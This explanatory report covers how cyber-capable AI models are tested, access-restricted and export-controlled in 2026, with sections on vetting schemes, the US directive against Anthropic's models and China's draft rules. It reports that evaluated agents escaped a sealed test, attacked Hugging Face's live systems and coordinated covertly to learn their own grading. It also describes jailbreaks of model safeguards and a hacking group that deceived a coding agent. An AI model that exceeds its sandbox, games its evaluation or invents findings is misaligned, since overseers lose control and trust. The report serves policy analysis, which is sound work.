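# International agreements on access to cyber-capable AI models: why they may or may not emerge

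## Cyber-capable AI models and how their makers limit who can use them

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to matter to attackers and defenders. A few companies in the United States and China build the strongest ones. Since April 2026, the leading American developers have offered their most permissive versions only to selected users, at first voluntarily and later under pressure from the US government. Other governments depend on these decisions but have little say in them. This raises the question of whether states could agree on common access controls, the rules and technical measures that determine who may use a model, for what, and with which safeguards.

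### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make the software do something its owner never intended. For example, a program may copy a long piece of text into memory meant for a short one, so that the extra text overwrites the instructions the computer will carry out next. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability, for instance to gain control of the machine. A patch is the corrected software that the maker sends out. The maker cannot patch a flaw it does not know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

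A patch protects a machine only once its owner installs it, which has usually taken weeks to months, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Organisations could tolerate this delay because attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities. This is partly because writing a working exploit used to take an expert a long time. A model that can write one in minutes or hours removes that protection.

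Defenders need the same skill as attackers. Someone who wants to repair a flaw must first find it, and often has to build an exploit to convince the software's maker that the flaw is serious. Up to that point, defenders and attackers do the same work. In July 2025 Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that hunts for vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be patched. Two months later Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the group delegated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the model. A tester's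 requests look much like an intruder's, so a developer that wants to serve only testers has to find out who is asking.

### What the strongest models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI had deliberately made the network weak, with a planted route through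 it and no defenders. It claimed only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the exercise, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart again tested models on a 32-step network of this kind, and the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

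On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in April, planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time.

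The costs were small. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the headline refers to the single best run, which cost about $50. AISI also observed that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, whereas earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

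Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get from them. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login credentials, but they started with roughly the access of an attacker who already has a foothold. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in.

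The absence of defenders is the most serious of these limits. In March the NCSC found that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and Zero Energy cannot show whether that has changed. The head start does not easily explain the central result, though, because the attack path was one that the designers themselves did not know of. AISI considers that the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk scale. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that level if it can either produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems with no human involved, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides evidence on the second criterion.

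Current models are further from a perfect score on tests that use real products. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, has them look for zero-days in such software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges graded Hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of those graded Elite.

A successful run costs $168, so almost anyone can afford one. The remaining barriers are the model's safeguards and limits on who can access it. The developer controls both only if it has kept control of the model itself.

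### Closed and open-weight models, producer and dependent states

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls or authorises, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, record it or block the customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Company access schemes therefore work only for closed models. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but AISI has found that the gap is narrowing.

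Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, divide countries in a similar way. Producer states, in practice the United States and China, host the developers of the most capable models. All others are dependent states to some degree, because their governments and firms rely on models made elsewhere. This division is unlikely to change quickly, because the two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such systems and the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

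Some dependent states are less dependent than others. Britain is dependent on this definition, but AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. Very few governments have had comparable access, and Britain has it by arrangement with the developers.

### How an access scheme works

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 and expanded in April, follows the usual sequence. Individuals apply through a web page, and companies ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a team. The applicant then verifies their identity by photographing a government-issued document, which an outside firm, Persona, processes. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that this self-service check was not enough for the strongest tools, which in April required a further application form.

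Users who pass the vetting get a model that refuses less. The standard model turns down many requests that a professional would think routine, because bad intent can't be ruled out. In April, OpenAI gave the top tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant tuned for defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the variant permits, among other things, the reverse engineering of binaries, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Analysts do this to examine suspected malware, but attackers also do it to look for flaws in commercial products. The scheme therefore limits use partly by the purpose the user declares and partly by which requests the model will answer.

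After admitting users, developers continue to scan their requests for signs of abuse. For accounts it judges to be higher risk, OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests and monitors more of the conversation. This depends on the developer being able to see the traffic. Some business customers have contracts under which OpenAI keeps no record of their data, and VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* notes that the permissive models may have extra limits for these customers.

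As a last step, the developer can withdraw access from one customer or from everyone, because the model runs on servers the developer controls. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models worldwide in response to a US export-control directive.

There is little point in vetting some users if the safeguards for everyone else fail. Those safeguards have improved but can still be bypassed. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try more than once.

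Anthropic reached a similar arrangement after first giving its strongest model to almost nobody. On 9 June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 went to approved institutions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, states that the current pair are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI now does much the same with GPT-6.2, reserving a version with fewer cyber refusals for approved security users in a programme called Daybreak. At both companies, the public already uses the dangerous model with filters, so the access decision is now about who can use it with fewer safeguards.

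### Project Glasswing and what defenders got from it

Project Glasswing was the first large trial of restricted access for defence. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, together with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The project aimed to let makers of widely used software find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had a comparable model. Eleven founding partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, and about 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to non-profit groups that maintain open-source software.

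OpenAI chose broader access than Glasswing and spoke of admitting thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches within a week of the Glasswing announcement. Broader access reaches hospitals and regional utilities whose software no large technology company maintains, but a larger group of users is harder to monitor, and someone could steal or misuse each added account.

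Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 findings that Anthropic had by then disclosed to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but confirmed patches for only 97 of them, about 6 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

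In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to judge for themselves. The second complaint has some force, since a total is difficult to check without a list of the flaws, although publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* mentions some outside checking by six independent security firms and says that 90 per cent of findings proved genuine. The low patch rate after six weeks is weaker evidence against the project than it looks, because the industry is used to delays of months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that by November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne,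 could point to more than a thousand vulnerabilities patched by the Linux kernel project in a single month. Horne credited AI in general, so it is still unclear how much the early-access schemes contributed.

The first round of Glasswing went mainly to organisations based in the United States. European governments and agencies were not included, and some of them asked why a private American company should decide a matter that affected their national security. The choice was not entirely Anthropic's. Just Security cites reports that the Trump administration resisted a plan to admit another 70 organisations.

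Anthropic widened the project on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements before it could start. The Cloud Security Alliance puts them in more than 15 countries. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly one of them. If so, it got the tool eight weeks after Apple and Microsoft, which had it from the first day. Eight weeks is a short time in diplomacy, but the project had found its first 10,000 serious flaws in less time than that.

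### Where company schemes break down

The European complaint would have been easier to answer if there had been a rule to cite. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse exists for those refused. It finds no shared standard among the companies. Some security researchers who were given access were unsure what kind they had received. An organisation that a developer turns away cannot appeal to an outside body. This is normal for a private company choosing its customers, but harder to defend once a country uses the product to help protect its power grid. RUSI draws a comparison with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European AI Office powers to demand information and evaluate models on a published legal basis. Those powers cover inspection by a regulator and do not give defenders access to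 a model, but they show that rules on access can be written down.

A more practical gap is that the companies often do not know a user's nationality. The June directive covered every foreign national, including people who lived in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from American users, so it shut out everybody. A scheme such as Trusted Access for Cyber checks identity documents, but only those of people who apply, and a driving licence does not usually show citizenship. A corporate customer typically holds one contract for a workforce of many nationalities. States that wanted to share out access by country would need a nationality check that the companies did not have in June.

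People can also bypass vetting. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors while the company was admitting about 50 organisations. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's account that the attackers use cheap open-weight models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers, whose customers never go through the identity check. So far these attacks have exploited only familiar weaknesses, which suggests that the restrictions, or the attackers' own limits, are still keeping the most advanced uses rare.

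The remaining gap is developers' own use of their models. Access schemes govern customers, but the company that trains a model is its first and least restricted user. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, through a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that nobody had authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

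Woodward and Rogoyski object to press accounts that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models did as instructed and that the people who switched off the safeguards and isolated the environment badly were at fault. They are right about who was responsible, but METR's findings fit less well with their claim that the models did as instructed, since no one had told the agents to set up a message board or investigate their own grading. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra took no part in the intrusion, and has built a test for the behaviour. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its assigned scope in 48.2 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in none.

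*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security evaluations that same summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Identity checks and customer tiers would not have prevented any of this, because no customer was involved. Experts commenting on the Hugging Face case observed that existing AI regulation does not cover a developer's internal use either. An agreement between states that dealt only with who may buy access would also leave internal use uncovered.

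## How a government turns access to a model into an export

No federal statute requires an American company to get permission before it releases an AI model. When the US government decided in June 2026 to stop foreigners from using two such models, it relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods, software and technical know-how. Lawyers still disagree about whether that law covers someone abroad who types a question into a model running on an American server.

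### Licences, deemed exports and "is-informed" letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the detailed rules. BIS keeps a list that gives each type of controlled item a code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

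The regulations also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled chip design abroad is an export. The law also treats showing it to a foreign engineer in California as an export to the engineer's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule applies to any "foreign person", which excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents. Defence contractors and chipmakers have worked under this rule for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. They screen their staff, log who opens which files, and apply for a separate licence for each foreign employee who needs controlled material.

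BIS normally changes its list by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can privately notify one company by letter that certain exports now need a licence. These "is-informed" letters take effect at once, bind only the company that receives them and skip the usual public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and a public rule has often followed. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the chip designer Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

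### From chips to model weights

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later. These controls limited who could train and run large models, but they did not cover the models themselves.

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration placed the weights of some AI models under export control with a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could obtain advanced chips and controlled weights fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. The rest of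 the world needed licences and faced national caps on chips. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also did not restrict customers who used a closed model over the internet, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Many companies had expected the rule to last in some form. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, a guide for the law firm's clients, had predicted that President Trump would keep enough of it to make preparation worthwhile. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, no entry on the control list covered AI models.

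### The June 2026 directive

The directive against those two models began with a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might reach the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for approved users of Mythos.

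About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, wherever they were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

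He did cite two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone that evening because it had no nationality check and, HSF Kramer reports, only 90 minutes to comply. A passport check would not have been enough, because a permanent resident with an Indian passport could lawfully use Fable but an Indian engineer on a work visa could not. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status. The company has since amended its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If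 it does so on a large scale, the government could enforce a later order country by country, without a worldwide shutdown.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours.

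Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all releases.

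Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This selective treatment led some observers to suspect retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A more charitable reading is also possible, because a jailbreak might obtain more than the minor flaws found in a demonstration, and Fable was more capable than GPT-5.5. The government disclosed no evidence that would show which reading is right.

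A second possible motive fits the cited provisions better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, also lost Mythos 5 in the shutdown, at least for a time, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The order was meant to keep the model from foreign intelligence services. The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, had been using Anthropic's technology through Project Glasswing. One of the outlet's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

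On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the institutions listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick called the institutions "trusted partners", but all appear to have been American. Semafor counted more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under export control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

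The list avoided the nationality problem by approving employers instead of individuals. A French analyst at an approved American bank could use Mythos, while a French bank had to wait without knowing for how long.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. These conditions deal with safeguards, and none restricts foreign users, which suggests that the ban on foreigners gave the government leverage over how Anthropic secured the model for everyone.

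### Is using a model an export?

The strongest legal objection to treating model access as an export is that access may not count as a "release". A deemed export happens only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the answer to a prompt, not the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

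BIS had also said for years that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies relied on and which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

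The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the finished product, yet the regulations do not treat giving that product to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If such slow, imperfect copying does not turn access into a release, distillation probably does not either.

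Rozenshtein, a law professor who considers the government's authority at least plausible, offers a better argument. He suggests that some of a model's outputs are themselves "technology". A working exploit, for example, could be information necessary for using intrusion software that the regulations already cover. The customer plainly receives the output, so this theory avoids the problem of release. But it supports controlling particular answers, and Lutnick's letter named two whole models. Rozenshtein accepts that the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Fable's filters could not be trusted to hold back the dangerous answers. The government's legal case would then depend on evidence about the jailbreak that it never disclosed.

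Rozenshtein thinks the law is clearest on the weights, which he regards as the technology itself. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers but not its customers. The company might need some of those researchers to repair the safeguards.

The provision on military intelligence also fits badly with a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities give some factual basis for the risk of their reaching foreign military intelligence. But the provision concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. Such a requirement covers people who are not military-intelligence users, such as a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract. The best defence is again practical. If a company cannot tell that lawyer from a Chinese intelligence officer, only a general ban will keep the officer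 out. This justifies a short emergency measure better than a standing rule, because a company given more time could learn to tell them apart.

Four members of the House, two from each party, raised a procedural objection in a letter dated 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The 2018 Act requires the government to consult across agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology for control. The members asked whether Commerce had followed these steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

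Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was already public, since the regulations exclude published software. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this argument as plausible. It seems weaker than the other objections, because Anthropic had offered Fable as a service without releasing the software, and had given Mythos only to approved institutions. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better, so American export law may have the least control over the models that are hardest to recall.

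No court had decided any of these questions when Commerce lifted the controls. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider doing the same because it may be quicker. Commerce could still send another such letter on the same untested authority. Mayer Brown describes a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would publish a temporary classification that sets the same technical threshold for every developer.

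### Voluntary review and licensing in practice

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared to rule out licensing. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can test them for cyber and other national-security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licensing or preclearance. The order also tells agencies to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

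OpenAI soon had reason to cooperate, and it did so without a letter from Commerce. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". About two weeks later, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

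The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework for these reviews. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the tests or when companies would begin using them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, and quotes a lobbyist who said it was never the right tool for Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

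Critics call the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but the steps together do, because the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Adam Conner, who wrote it, developed the point in the legal publication Lawfare in October.

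His think tank opposes the administration on many subjects, but the argument does not depend on assuming the administration has bad motives. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product for 18 days will find it hard to decline a voluntary review. HSF Kramer, which advises businesses, reached much the same conclusion about the risk of staying out. Still, a true licensing law would forbid release without permission, and the June order expressly creates no such requirement. The two known interventions were short, and both companies have since released more capable models.

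For other governments, the secrecy is a bigger problem than the label. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders cannot find out: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, which partly answers the last question. But the test shows only that sharing with one close ally is possible, not on what terms or whether other governments could get the same access.

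Attempts to obtain the text had failed by early November. In September, a group suing under the Freedom of Information Act reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over the key documents. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

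As of early December 2026, Fable and Mythos need no export licence and the review remains voluntary. But the US government still has not published criteria that foreign governments could use to predict when it might restrict the next model, and it has no rule that they could copy or offer to join.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed a more conventional kind of control, publishing a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to install a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre, though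 a customer in Malaysia could still use the same model on a server in China.

The Chinese draft is close to American law as it stood before 12 June 2026. Both the draft and the 2025 diffusion rule treat moving the technology as the export and do not restrict remote use. Lutnick's letter in practice treated remote use as the export, since the weights of Fable and Mythos had never left servers that Anthropic controlled or authorised. A joint rule would first have to define "export".

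The two governments also differ on open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out. The Chinese draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, but it provides for simplified licensing of open-source exports. If the ministry applies this licensing to new models, it could object before a Chinese developer publishes the weights, after which no government can stop them from spreading. The ministry seems not to intend to object often, since the draft calls the licensing "simplified" and the ministry has said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

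The ministry lists preventing misuse as one of its aims. The draft would only partly achieve this for cyber-capable models, because it does more to keep Chinese technology from moving abroad than to stop foreigners from using it. A foreign attacker could still use a restricted model through an API unless the developer's safeguards prevented it.

Until the final version of the list takes effect, Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

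## How long a restriction lasts before the capability spreads

Company vetting and export controls can delay the spread of a capability but can't prevent it. The benefit to defenders depends on the length of the control window, which is the time between their first use of a restricted model and the arrival of comparable capability that nobody can restrict. Most estimates of this window from 2026 are between three and seven months.

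### What closes the window

A restriction permanently stops containing a capability once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. The company then released them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

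Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added filters and monitoring, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past these safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. The researchers published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the British institute had also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested earlier in the summer.

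Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, at least for the thief. By contrast, a developer can still stop misuse through ordinary accounts, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group built its own software around Anthropic's coding agent, which then scouted networks, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. The human operators stepped in at only a few decision points. They targeted technology, finance and chemical companies and government bodies. Their tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, but the volume of work and the way the group had organised it struck independent analysts. The agent also overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them. Anthropic caught the campaign because it ran through a service the company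 could monitor. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have had no activity to monitor.

A rival can also copy a closed model by distillation. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A day later, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic 2026) replied that this had been true a few months before but was no longer consistently so, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Even a poor copy can spread some of the capability widely if its maker publishes the weights.

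Other developers may develop the same capability independently. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. This overstated the change a little, because many of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to their maximum score and so hid a real difference in exploit development, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still restrict it. A second closed developer doesn't end the window, but makes it depend on the restraint of two companies.

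### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore had a few days to test the model before anyone could download it. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

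One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a vulnerability and scores how far it gets towards a complete exploit, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the strongest closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

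On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had thus roughly caught up with the model that came second to Mythos Preview in April.

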